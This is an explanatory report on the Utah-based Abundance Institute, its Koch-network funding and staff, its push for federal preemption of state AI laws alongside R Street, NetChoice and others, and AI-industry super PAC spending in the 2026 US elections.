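# The Abundance Institute and its allies in United States AI policy

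## The institute's origins, people and funding

The Abundance Institute is a nonprofit policy group in Utah that works on artificial intelligence and energy. Chris Koopman, a lawyer and technology-policy researcher, founded it in 2024 and is its chief executive. Its stated mission is to create the culture and policies in which emerging technologies can "grow, thrive, and reach their full potential". According to the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, it has a team of 12, who write, make videos, hold events and talk to officials at state capitols.

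That partnership dates from March 2025, as Deseret News (2025) reported. The university offers credibility and access to researchers who have faced regulation in their own work, while the institute offers advice on policy barriers, starting with AI and energy.

### What it wants in AI policy

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A moratorium is a form of preemption that bars states from enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years. The House passed a ten-year moratorium in 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, but the moratorium failed in the Senate after opposition from both parties, as Fortune (2025) reported. Supporters of preemption, who include think tanks, advocacy groups, trade associations and investors, use the word "patchwork" for AI laws that differ between states. "Pro-innovation coalition" is a convenient name for these supporters,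 who have no formal organization.

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, two of the institute's staff set out their demands in detail in *Comment on Request for Information* (Chilson and Smith, 2025). Chilson was the institute's head of AI policy and Smith was its energy policy lead. In a disclaimer on the first page, they state that the views are their own, so the comment is good evidence of what the heads of the two programmes want and weaker evidence of the institute's formal position.

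Their complaint was that state legislatures had more than 700 AI bills under consideration by the end of February 2025, and that Colorado had already passed a broad law that "no one knows how to implement". They asked the president for an executive order committing the government to a single national regime, one that would be "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led". An executive order cannot simply repeal a state law, and most of the levers they proposed are indirect:

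- Federal agencies would announce when a state's AI rules would cost it money from federal spending programmes, including those for semiconductors and broadband.
- Projects in states with AI-friendly rules would get priority for federal permits.
- Federal contractors would be exempt from state AI rules that got in the way of their contracts.
- The Attorney General would prepare to support private lawsuits under the dormant commerce clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits how far states may burden trade across state lines.

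They wanted Congress to enact actual preemption, and they sketched some laws that might go with it. One would limit the liability of companies that build general-purpose AI models when others use those models to cause harm. Another, a "safe harbor", would list a few light practices and exempt developers who followed them from other state and federal requirements. A "right to compute" law would require government to show that any limit on owning or using computing power for lawful purposes was necessary and narrowly drawn.

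Chilson and Smith want the national rule to be both uniform and light, and their safe harbor would lift federal requirements along with state ones. The patchwork of state laws is an argument for uniformity, but a single strict federal law would also fix it, so a light rule needs its own defence.

The comment favored a light touch on companies but an active role for Washington, calling for "muscular executive action". The Vice President's office and the White House's regulatory reviewers would vet every proposed federal AI rule against a benefit-cost test. A federal "sandbox" would let companies negotiate temporary relief from regulations. The AI Safety Institute, a government body, would become the AI Standards Institute and lose any part in contested policy decisions. On energy, Chilson and Smith wanted grid operators to connect new power plants and large new customers within a year, and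 faster permits for all energy sources.

### From Mercatus to Logan

Koopman came to this work from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. Richard Fink, an executive at Koch Industries, founded Mercatus with grant money from the industrialist Charles Koch, and both men still sit on its board, according to DeSmog's *How a ‘Pro-Climate’ Charity Channelled Cash to a Koch-Funded Think Tank* (2025). DeSmog is a climate news site that is critical of Koch, but board seats are easy to check. Koch also founded the Stand Together network of philanthropic and political organisations, which includes the grant-maker Stand Together Trust and the campaign group Americans for Prosperity. Brian Hooks, a senior figure at the Trust, also sits on the Mercatus board.

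Koopman was a senior research fellow at Mercatus, where he directed the Technology Policy Program. In 2018 he moved to Logan, Utah, to join the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre at Utah State University that was about a year old. He started as senior director of strategy and research and later became executive director. *Christopher Koopman*, the Center's biography of him, lists both his job at the institute and a current position as senior affiliated scholar at Mercatus.

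The Utah centre also has Koch origins. SourceWatch's *Center for Growth and Opportunity* traces it to a $25 million contract signed in 2017 between Koch and Utah State University, which required the creation of a new nonprofit tied to the university. SourceWatch is a wiki published by the Center for Media and Democracy, a left-leaning watchdog, and its tone is hostile, but its specific claims are useful. It reports that the centre's staff do not work for the university, that public-records law does not cover the centre, and that the contract installed a board with a veto over new hires. Some faculty feared that the centre would become "the next Mercatus Center".

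The Charles Koch Foundation's *The Center for Growth and Opportunity* (2021) gives a friendlier description, praising the centre for trying to bring back the "sense of wonder and optimism" behind great discoveries. Koopman's institute now expresses much the same optimism about technology, which was part of the Utah centre's programme at least three years before the institute opened.

Neil Chilson joined the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, in January 2014, advised its acting chairman Maureen Ohlhausen and became its chief technologist. He then went to Stand Together, where he led technology policy "and related grant-making", according to the organisation's speaker biography, *Neil Chilson*. He next moved to the Utah centre as a senior research fellow, and from there to the institute, according to *About Neil*, a biography on the website of Congress.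 Chilson therefore worked on the network's grant-making before working for two organisations that the network funded. Which grants he handled is not public.

Others came to the institute from the Utah centre. Josh T. Smith, Chilson's co-author, ran research programmes there and was previously an analyst at Strata Policy, according to IEEE PES's *Josh T. Smith*. SourceWatch describes Strata as a Koch-funded think tank with close ties to Utah State. The economist Eli Dourado was a senior research fellow at the centre in 2021, and LinkedIn now lists him among the Abundance Institute's people.

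The institute has many of the same people as the centre, but it is a legally separate organisation with its own tax number, and the University of Utah calls it independent. It did not replace the centre. Stand Together Trust's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists grants to both, at addresses in Logan. In an informal account of the founding, Koopman told the University of Utah that after years of studying obstacles to new technology, "several of us decided to roll up our sleeves". He did not mention any transfer of money, contracts or programmes from the centre. The institute is probably best described as a new organisation that people from the centre set up. Calling it a spin-off would require a document showing that the centre itself was involved.

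### Permissionless innovation

These people share a belief in permissionless innovation, the view that society should allow new technologies by default and deal with harms as they appear. This puts the burden of proof on regulators, who must show that a product does harm before restricting it. A licensing system instead requires developers to show that a product is safe before selling it.

Koopman argues for it from history. The World Wide Web opened to the public in the early 1990s with few rules, and enormous growth followed. The institute's partners at the University of Utah add a list of old fears that now look silly, such as that cycling caused appendicitis and that listening to the radio softened the brain. The list is weak evidence, because anyone can compile one from fears that came to nothing and leave out those that proved right. The web is a better example, but it supports the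 rule only for technologies whose harms arrive slowly enough, and on a small enough scale, for courts and legislators to correct them afterwards. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI is such a technology.

Chilson and Smith argue that AI models are general-purpose software that poses no inherent risk to consumers until someone applies it to a particular purpose. They conclude that government should regulate uses, and that liability should fall on the company that deploys a model rather than the one that built it. They cite New York's deepfake law, which targets people who make and spread harmful fakes and leaves the makers of image generators alone. Readers who think some dangers lie in what a model can do, regardless of who uses it, will reject the premise and therefore most of the programme.

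The best-known advocate of permissionless innovation is Adam Thierer, who worked on it at Mercatus and later moved to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. In 2022 he and Chilson, who is now at the Abundance Institute, wrote a paper against what they called the coming onslaught of "algorithmic fairness" regulations. Chilson and Smith cited it in their 2025 comment. The Regulatory Transparency Project of the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network, published the paper, and Koopman belongs to that project's working group on emerging technology. Because the paper is older than the institute, it is evidence that the two men worked together but not that their present employers have.

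Dean Ball, a former Mercatus fellow, became an AI adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and was "intimately involved in the drafting" of the AI Action Plan, according to DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* (2025). He then became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that The American Prospect says Charles Koch seeded. Ball was helping to write the plan while the Abundance Institute, founded by another Mercatus alumnus, was submitting suggestions for it. That would have made contact easy, but DeSmog reports none between Ball and the institute, and a shared former employer does not mean that Ball holds Koopman's or Chilson's views.

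Americans for Prosperity wrote to the same federal office that March. DeSmog reported that its analysts objected to more than 800 state AI proposals, which they thought were "couched in fear of the technology", and asked for less regulation of energy. Their positions clearly overlap with Chilson and Smith's, as one would expect from two groups in the same network with the same outlook, whether or not they compared drafts.

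### The money

Stand Together Trust gave the Abundance Institute $5,720,600 in 2024, according to the Trust's Form 990, the annual return that nonprofits file with the tax authorities. The Trust files under its legal name, The Seminar Network, Inc. The stated purpose was "General Operating", so the institute could spend the money on any of its work. Only three of the Trust's more than 200 grantees received more: an education fund called VELA, the free-speech group FIRE, and Khan Academy.

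| Recipient | Grant from Stand Together Trust, 2024 | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance Institute | $5,720,600 | General Operating |
| Center for Growth and Opportunity | $395,318 | "KAP" (no explanation given) |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | $220,000 | General Operating |
| R Street Institute | $215,908 | General Operating |
| Mercatus Center | $71,730 | General Operating |

The third row is included for comparison, because the Center for Democracy & Technology is a digital-rights group outside the pro-innovation coalition. The center received slightly more than R Street did, and the Brookings Institution received $50,000, so a grant of this size from the Trust is weak evidence of a group's position on AI. The Mercatus figure understates Koch support, since DeSmog reports that Mercatus has received millions of dollars from the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation. NetChoice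 and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups also allied with the institute, are not on the list.

The institute's case is different because the grant seems to have provided most of its income. Civic Intelligence's *Utah Nonprofit Organizations*, an online directory, gives the institute revenue of $7,096,663 and assets of $1,532,853 in its 2024 filing. These figures still need checking against the institute's own return. If they are right and the filing covers the same calendar year as the Trust's, the grant came to about 81 per cent of the institute's revenue. The reported assets equal a little over a fifth of that revenue and would not have kept the institute going for long without new grants.

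The Trust's executive director, Derek Johnson, also appears to sit on the institute's board. The Org's *Derek Johnson*, a profile in a business directory, dates his seat to April 2024, and LinkedIn lists him among the institute's people. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Derek Johnson* confirms his job at the Trust and names him as chair of the Utah centre's board, but does not mention the institute. His seat on the institute's board is therefore likely, though a board list from the institute would be better evidence. If the date is right, Johnson joined in the same year that the Trust provided most of the institute's income.

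Johnson also chairs the board of VELA, the Trust's largest grantee of 2024. The Trust has a conflict-of-interest policy, and its lawyers review transactions for possible conflicts. The Trust's tax return does not record who approved the institute's grant or whether Johnson took part. The Trust forbids grantees from spending its money on lobbying or politics and may ask them to report how they spent it.

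The Trust also has a financial interest in AI, though a modest one by its standards. It owned 99.79 per cent of a partnership called Trust Ventures AI Fund, and its share of the fund's assets was about $6.3 million at the end of 2024. The return does not list the companies the fund invests in.

The Trust received $152.8 million in contributions in 2024 and withheld the contributors' names, as the law allows. Charles Koch's son Chase is one of its four directors, so "Koch network money" is a fair description of its $5.7 million grant to the institute, but outsiders cannot trace the grant to a particular donor. The donors behind the other $1.4 million or so of the institute's apparent revenue are also undisclosed. The institute invites tax-deductible gifts from the public, which may account for some of it. No public statement by the institute about its large funders has been found, although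 one may exist.

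## Joint letters with R Street and other think tanks

A coalition letter is a public letter to lawmakers signed by several organisations. Usually one group writes the text and sends it to others it expects to agree, and each signs, asks for changes or declines. Signing commits a group only to the letter's text, not to the other signers' wider views. It also requires very little of a group, so a shared letter is weaker evidence of an alliance than shared staff or money.

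People sign coalition letters on behalf of their organisations, so the two letters of early 2026 show what the Abundance Institute itself was willing to endorse. Chilson and Smith's 2025 comment is weaker evidence of this because they published it under a disclaimer that the views were their own.

Americans for Prosperity led the first joint letter. It belongs to the Koch network, whose trust funds the institute and, on a much smaller scale, R Street. Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that signed the letter, wrote in *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* that Americans for Prosperity had "spearheaded" the effort. No available document names the person who drafted the text, the groups that Americans for Prosperity approached or any that refused. Brent Gardner, the chief lobbyist of Americans for Prosperity, is the first signer on both letters, and the other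 signers are listed in roughly alphabetical order. That suggests his organization also led the second letter, although Independent Women, another signer, published it.

### The January letter

On 28 January 2026, 43 organisations asked Congress to preempt "certain state laws and regulations specific to artificial intelligence" for a limited time. The signature pages of Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) list Chilson for the institute, Adam Thierer for R Street and Amy Bos for the trade group NetChoice. R Street also posted the text on its website as *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The signers did not say how many years they wanted or which state laws they meant. This presumably made the letter easier to sign, but it leaves unclear what any signer would accept in a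 bill.

The signers warned that fragmented state rules threaten national security and economic competitiveness. They also wrote that a patchwork makes compliance more expensive, leaving consumers with higher prices and fewer choices. The letter contains no figures, but two months earlier R Street's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* (2025) had cited an estimate that Colorado's broad AI law would eliminate 40,000 jobs and reduce output by $7 billion by 2030. Colorado replaced that law with a lighter one in May 2026, so the forecast can't be tested.

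The signers also pointed to the hundreds of AI bills that states had introduced. Companies have to comply only with the ones that pass, though there are still many of those. In R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, Thierer and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas and senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, reported more than 1,200 proposals in 2025, of which more than 180, or roughly one in seven, became law.

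The signers argued that large firms can absorb the cost of vague and inconsistent rules but startups cannot. This is a reasonable objection to a law as broad as Colorado's first attempt. Few startups build large advanced models, so the objection is weaker against the safety laws in California and New York, which apply to developers of those models, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report.

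They also warned that a handful of states could end up setting the rules for everyone. Frazier and Thierer argue this by contrasting AI with pork. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in conditions below the state's standards, partly because farmers could raise some pigs for California and the rest as before. They argue that AI is different because a lab trains a model once for the whole country, and even the richest labs could not afford to train to two standards. For that last claim they cite only Thierer's own testimony to Congress, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025). The argument seems right for laws about training but much weaker for laws about what an employer or insurer may do with a finished product.

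It is also in tension with the complaint about cost. If every lab builds to California's standard, each lab has one set of rules to follow, and the remaining objection is that Californians wrote them. The signers do make that objection, saying that the situation "undermines democratic accountability", but it is separate from the argument about fifty conflicting rulebooks.

### Whether existing law is enough

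The January signers said they did not want to leave AI unregulated, because existing laws and federal agencies would continue to apply. Their opponents dispute this claim more than any other in the letter. In November 2025 Demand Progress, a left-leaning campaign group, organised a letter to Congress from more than 250 organisations, including Mozilla and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The organisations told Congress that a ban on state AI laws would invalidate protections for civil rights and children's privacy, as Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) reports.

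Both sides are partly right, since they have different laws in mind. The coalition's proposals would keep state laws against fraud, discrimination and defective products but preempt most laws that single out AI. Frazier and Thierer acknowledge that the surviving laws generally apply after someone has shown harm, so preemption would chiefly remove duties to test, audit or disclose in advance. Believers in permissionless innovation would consider that a small loss. But the 250 organisations were also thinking of biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and a lawsuit after such an attack would do little to remedy the harm.

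History gives the opponents some support, since Congress has rarely overridden state law without putting a federal rule in its place (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, offer two exceptions. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 stopped states from keeping companies out of the telephone business, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped them from singling out online commerce for special taxes. They write that Congress did not substitute a new regime in either case. But these laws removed barriers to entry and taxes, not safety rules. For medicines, the product safety example in their list of precedents, a federal standard replaced the state ones.

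The signers respond that the pause would be temporary. It would give Congress time to write a national framework, and states would regain their powers if Congress failed. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a reply to Frazier and Thierer on the New York State Senate's website, calls this sort of comparison a false choice because Washington is unlikely to pass a strong law, which makes the alternative to state law almost no law. A pause could make a strong federal law even less likely, since companies already free of state rules would have little reason to bargain for federal ones. Much depends on the length of the pause, which the signers did not specify.

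### The March letter

The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A second letter, dated 24 March and published by Independent Women (2026), urged Congress to adopt the framework. The letter describes the framework as delivered "today", so the drafters probably wrote it for release on the 20th.

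| | 28 January 2026 | 24 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request to Congress | Preempt certain AI-specific state laws | Adopt the president's framework |
| Time limit | "Temporary", no number of years | None mentioned |
| Signature lines | 43 | 32 |
| Abundance Institute | Chilson | Chilson |
| R Street Institute | Thierer | Not on the list |
| NetChoice | Bos | Bos |

Twenty-eight groups signed both letters. Fifteen groups that signed in January did not sign in March, including R Street, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Goldwater Institute and the Mackinac Center. The March letter lists four new signers, but two of them are Advancing American Freedom and its own Plymouth Institute, so the March total is arguably 31 organisations rather than 32.

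The two texts differ in ways that could matter to a signer. The March letter contains far more praise of President Trump and no promise that preemption would be temporary. It is also clearer that states could still enforce their laws to protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers. But no explanation from R Street for its absence has turned up, and the list of signers doesn't show whether it refused to sign or was never asked. The comparison shows only that the institute endorsed the president's framework in this letter and R Street did not.

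### Four attempts in just over a year

In June 2026 Michael Moore, a Democratic state senator in Massachusetts who opposes preemption, called the latest preemption bill the fourth attempt in just over a year (Office of Senator Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026).

The first was the ten-year moratorium, which its supporters put in a budget bill that needed only 51 votes in the Senate instead of the usual 60. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Thierer and Frazier, who was not yet describing himself as an institute fellow, kept arguing for a national standard. They warned in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that without one the "big blues", meaning large Democratic states, would "impose their will" on everyone else.

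In *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Quinlan (2025) reported that Republicans tried again that November through the annual defence bill. R Street supported this route and suggested a "multi-year" pause, together with federal action on some of the states' concerns, such as chatbots and child safety. The 250 organisations wrote their letter to oppose this attempt, and Congress left the provision out.

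Trump then acted alone, and in an executive order of 11 December 2025 he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced the law before any court ruled, Broadband Breakfast reports. By mid-June the Associated Press had found no sign that the White House had withheld money from any state, and legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the year before.

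The coalition sent the January and March letters during this period, when it had the president's support but still needed Congress to pass a statute.

The fourth attempt came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It was narrower than the moratorium, which had also covered AI systems and automated decisions. It also included federal rules on catastrophic risk, which partly addressed the complaint about preemption without protection.

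That did not satisfy the critics. LawAI, a legal research group, liked the draft's safety rules but judged it harmful overall because the preemption was so sweeping. On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to reject the clause. They argued that federal protections should come first, and that technology companies would use the clause in court against state laws it was never meant to cover. The coalition cannot easily answer the second argument, because its reassurances depend on courts reading such clauses narrowly.

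Taylor Barkley, the institute's director of public policy, replied to this kind of opposition in an article for the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. Barkley concedes that federal preemption language "may not be perfect" but prefers it to fragmentation, which is a real argument. Barkley also treats the united opposition of state officials as proof that the country needs preemption. That argument could be made against any opposition, so it should not persuade anyone undecided.

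Industry groups, including NetChoice, also disliked parts of the draft. No statements on it from the institute or R Street have been found, though some may exist.

### Where the institute and R Street differ

Staff at the two organisations also write together, which is better evidence of a working relationship than appearing in the same list of 43 names. Frazier and Thierer have written a series of articles on preemption and testified at the same House hearing in September 2025. In June 2026, Chilson and Thierer published a joint post, *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (2026), after the government used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's newest models and the company shut them off for everyone. They called the government's restriction arbitrary and asked Congress for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", run by civilian authorities. Later that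 month, Chilson (2026) cited the post in testimony to a House committee.

That request differs from what the institute's staff wanted in 2025, when Chilson and Smith proposed keeping the federal AI Safety Institute out of contested policy decisions. Frazier and Thierer would now let that body, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set federal guidelines similar to the frontier safety laws of New York and California, so that states no longer set such rules.

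The few differences are more about method than aims. Chilson and Smith looked first to an executive order. R Street was open to executive action but called legislation "the best solution", partly because it did not want to leave the matter to future administrations. By June 2026 Chilson was appealing to Congress as well.

R Street has been more explicit about what states should keep, listing civil rights law, consumer protection and the permitting of data centres. Frazier and Thierer add state governments' own use of AI. Neither organisation appears to have committed to a particular number of years.

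They answer the states' rights objection in much the same way. R Street argues that federalism divides responsibilities, and that the founders gave Congress power over interstate trade after the states had obstructed it under the Articles of Confederation. In an interview with Nicastro (2025), in *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*, Chilson compares state laws to laboratory experiments: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." The reply on the New York State Senate's website objects that Frazier never explains how AI differs from abortion or gun control, which many conservatives would leave to the states. The obvious answer is that AI involves interstate commerce, but that argument applies better to a model sold nationwide than to a state's rules for its own landlords and employers.

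### After the November 2026 elections

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. General laws, rules for companies that use AI, and protections for minors would stand. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had helped organise the 203 legislators, welcomed some of the changes but still objected to the preemption clause, according to ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*.

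Democrats then won control of the House from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law sets a minimum, stricter state laws survive and weaker ones give way. The coalition wants a federal rule that states cannot exceed, which is nearly the opposite. Under a floor, California could keep its rules, and companies would have to comply with federal rules as well.

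Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that Trump can still veto a bill he thinks regulates too heavily. A preemption law therefore has to satisfy both a Democratic House and an administration that wants to keep regulation light. If they agreed on a federal floor, a court would most likely have to decide which state laws are "more protective" than the federal one.

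## Industry allies: NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and Andreessen Horowitz

Technology companies have a stake in preemption, and some of the institute's allies represent or invest in those companies. These allies can also do things the institute cannot. As a charity, the institute can publish, testify and do limited lobbying, but federal tax law forbids it to support or oppose candidates. A trade association can lobby as much as its members will pay for, and can sue a state on their behalf. An investment firm and its founders can spend without limit on elections.

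### NetChoice in court

NetChoice is a trade association whose members have included Amazon, Google and Meta. It signed both 2026 coalition letters alongside the institute, but it is better known for suing states over their technology laws. An association can bring such a case if the law would harm its members, and the companies need not be plaintiffs. The institute has no member companies and would struggle to show a court that a state AI law had harmed it.

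NetChoice lists several court wins on its website. A federal court permanently struck down an Ohio age-verification law, and another court found "no evidence" that Arkansas's Act 689 would protect minors online. NetChoice also claims a Supreme Court victory for its "core First Amendment arguments" against Texas and Florida laws on how social media platforms moderate posts. In 2024, the Court accepted much of NetChoice's reasoning but sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the laws could stand.

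In California, NetChoice sued over SB 976, which restricts "addictive feeds" for children. The privacy group EPIC (2024) urged the court to let the law take effect, arguing that it regulates harmful product features, not the content people see. The Chamber of Progress, a centre-left industry group, supported NetChoice on appeal. Its *Amicus Brief in Support of NetChoice* (2025) argued that choosing what to put in a feed is a form of editing, and that the law would harm marginalised young people.

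The same dispute now arises over AI. In a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress filed a joint brief asking the judge to pause the case and allow an immediate appeal. If higher courts decide that chatbot output is protected speech, many state AI laws will be open to constitutional challenge, whatever Congress does about preemption. NetChoice has also backed the platforms X and Rumble in their challenge to AB 2655, California's law on election deepfakes. It argued that the law is already preempted by Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post.

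No brief by the Abundance Institute in an AI case has turned up, though one may exist.

### The Chamber of Progress and SB 1047

The Chamber of Progress says its corporate partners can't vote on or veto its positions. This is a weaker protection than it sounds, because a partner that dislikes a position can still leave.

In August 2024 the group published a letter asking California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto SB 1047. The bill would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists eight signers, including NetChoice, R Street and TechFreedom. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

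The signers called the harms the bill aimed to prevent, such as mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, "theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real". But the economic damage was also a forecast, because the bill had not taken effect. Their complaint that developers could not tell which models the bill covered was stronger, although redrafting might have fixed that.

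The institute, which was new at the time, is not among the eight signers, and there is no record of whether anyone asked it to sign. No known document from any other date was signed by both the institute and the Chamber of Progress. Their only documented connection is that NetChoice and R Street have each signed letters with the institute and, separately, with the Chamber of Progress.

The Chamber of Progress's current view of preemption is also unclear, since we found no recent statement of it. Its opposition to one California bill doesn't show whether it would want every state barred from passing such a bill, or what it would want from Congress in return.

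### Andreessen Horowitz and the SANDBOX Act

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so it gains if regulation costs them less. The firm and OpenAI both supported the ten-year moratorium that failed in the Senate, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for AI legislation and a bill to go with it, the SANDBOX Act. The committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* has 25 names, including the Abundance Institute, Andreessen Horowitz, NetChoice, Americans for Prosperity, Meta, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. R Street and the Chamber of Progress are not on it.

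Erwin, who supports the bill, writes in *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* that it would let AI developers request waivers from regulations that hold back their work. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy could also identify an existing rule as a barrier to innovation and send it to Congress for a repeal vote. Utah already had a similar programme. Erwin was writing for Digital Liberty, a project of Americans for Tax Reform, which is also on the committee's list.

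The framework included preemption, but the bill did not. The framework had five broad aims, and Cruz had written legislation for only part of one. The other aims covered free speech, fraud and impersonation, and human dignity, including a ban on AI-driven eugenics. The committee published a single list for the framework and the bill, so organisations that cared only about waivers can't be distinguished on it from those that cared mostly about preemption. The list is also weaker evidence of an alliance than a coalition letter, since it doesn't show that the 25 organisations agreed on a common text or even spoke to one another.

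Erwin is unusually open about the possibility that a temporary AI moratorium could become permanent, and offers the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent. Congress passed that act as a temporary measure, renewed it repeatedly, and made it permanent "once everyone was used to it". Opponents of the January 2026 letter, which asked for a temporary pause, could fairly quote this against it.

The institute's support for Cruz's plan is easy to explain without any influence from Andreessen Horowitz. Chilson and Smith had asked for a federal sandbox, preemption and faster permits six months earlier, and the plan contained all three.

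### Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz helped start a super PAC, Leading the Future, in August 2025 with about $100 million. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Other backers included OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway. Its leaders are Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt, who worked on Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that they hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had helped unseat a hostile senator in 2024. Vlasto is also Fairshake's spokesman.

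Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million to the super PAC Leading the Future in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, the firm and its founders gave another $25 million, which was all the super PAC raised that quarter, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. That brought their total to about $50 million, over a third of the $140 million that Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised. The super PAC passes money to two affiliates, American Mission for Republican candidates and Think Big for Democrats.

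It also has a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, which runs advertisements in favour of federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). As a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Build American AI may campaign on issues without naming its donors. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* traced $500,000 to it from Leading the Future by the end of 2025. Eight months later it had about $50 million in cash, according to Curi's *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Leading the Future may have given more in the meantime, but the sources of most of that money are not public.

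Build American AI announced that it would spend millions of dollars promoting data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, and set up its own super PAC. It planned to expand the campaign as state legislatures drafted bills for 2027. So one of the coalition's richest members is preparing to lobby the states while the coalition asks Congress to take AI regulation away from them.

### The 2026 elections

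According to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries by July, and only one had lost. Such win rates can mislead, because a super PAC can raise its rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

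The most expensive fight was over a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law. Public First, a rival network backed by the AI company Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher told both sides, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

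It then became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that AI super PACs had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

The bet in that title was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator. Stan puts it at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, whose advertisements called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that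 AI money in politics was clearly not working.

It is unclear how much AI contributed to these candidates' defeats. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI. But it gives no matching figure for the Republicans who won, so the number may only reflect a bad election for a party that mostly supports data centres. South Carolina is better evidence because Andrews made data centres an issue, though voters there had plenty of other reasons to turn against a Republican.

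### Industry influence

Critics have long said that free-market think tanks serve the companies that benefit from their advice. The Revolving Door Project (2025), a watchdog that studies corporate influence on government, reported on the wider abundance movement's funders and the ties between its groups. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* quotes a reply from Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank. He told a 2025 conference that the movement was "not this astroturfed conspiracy", using a term for campaigns that pretend to come from ordinary people. That exchange was about a much larger group of organisations, so the Utah-based Abundance Institute needs to be judged on its own record.

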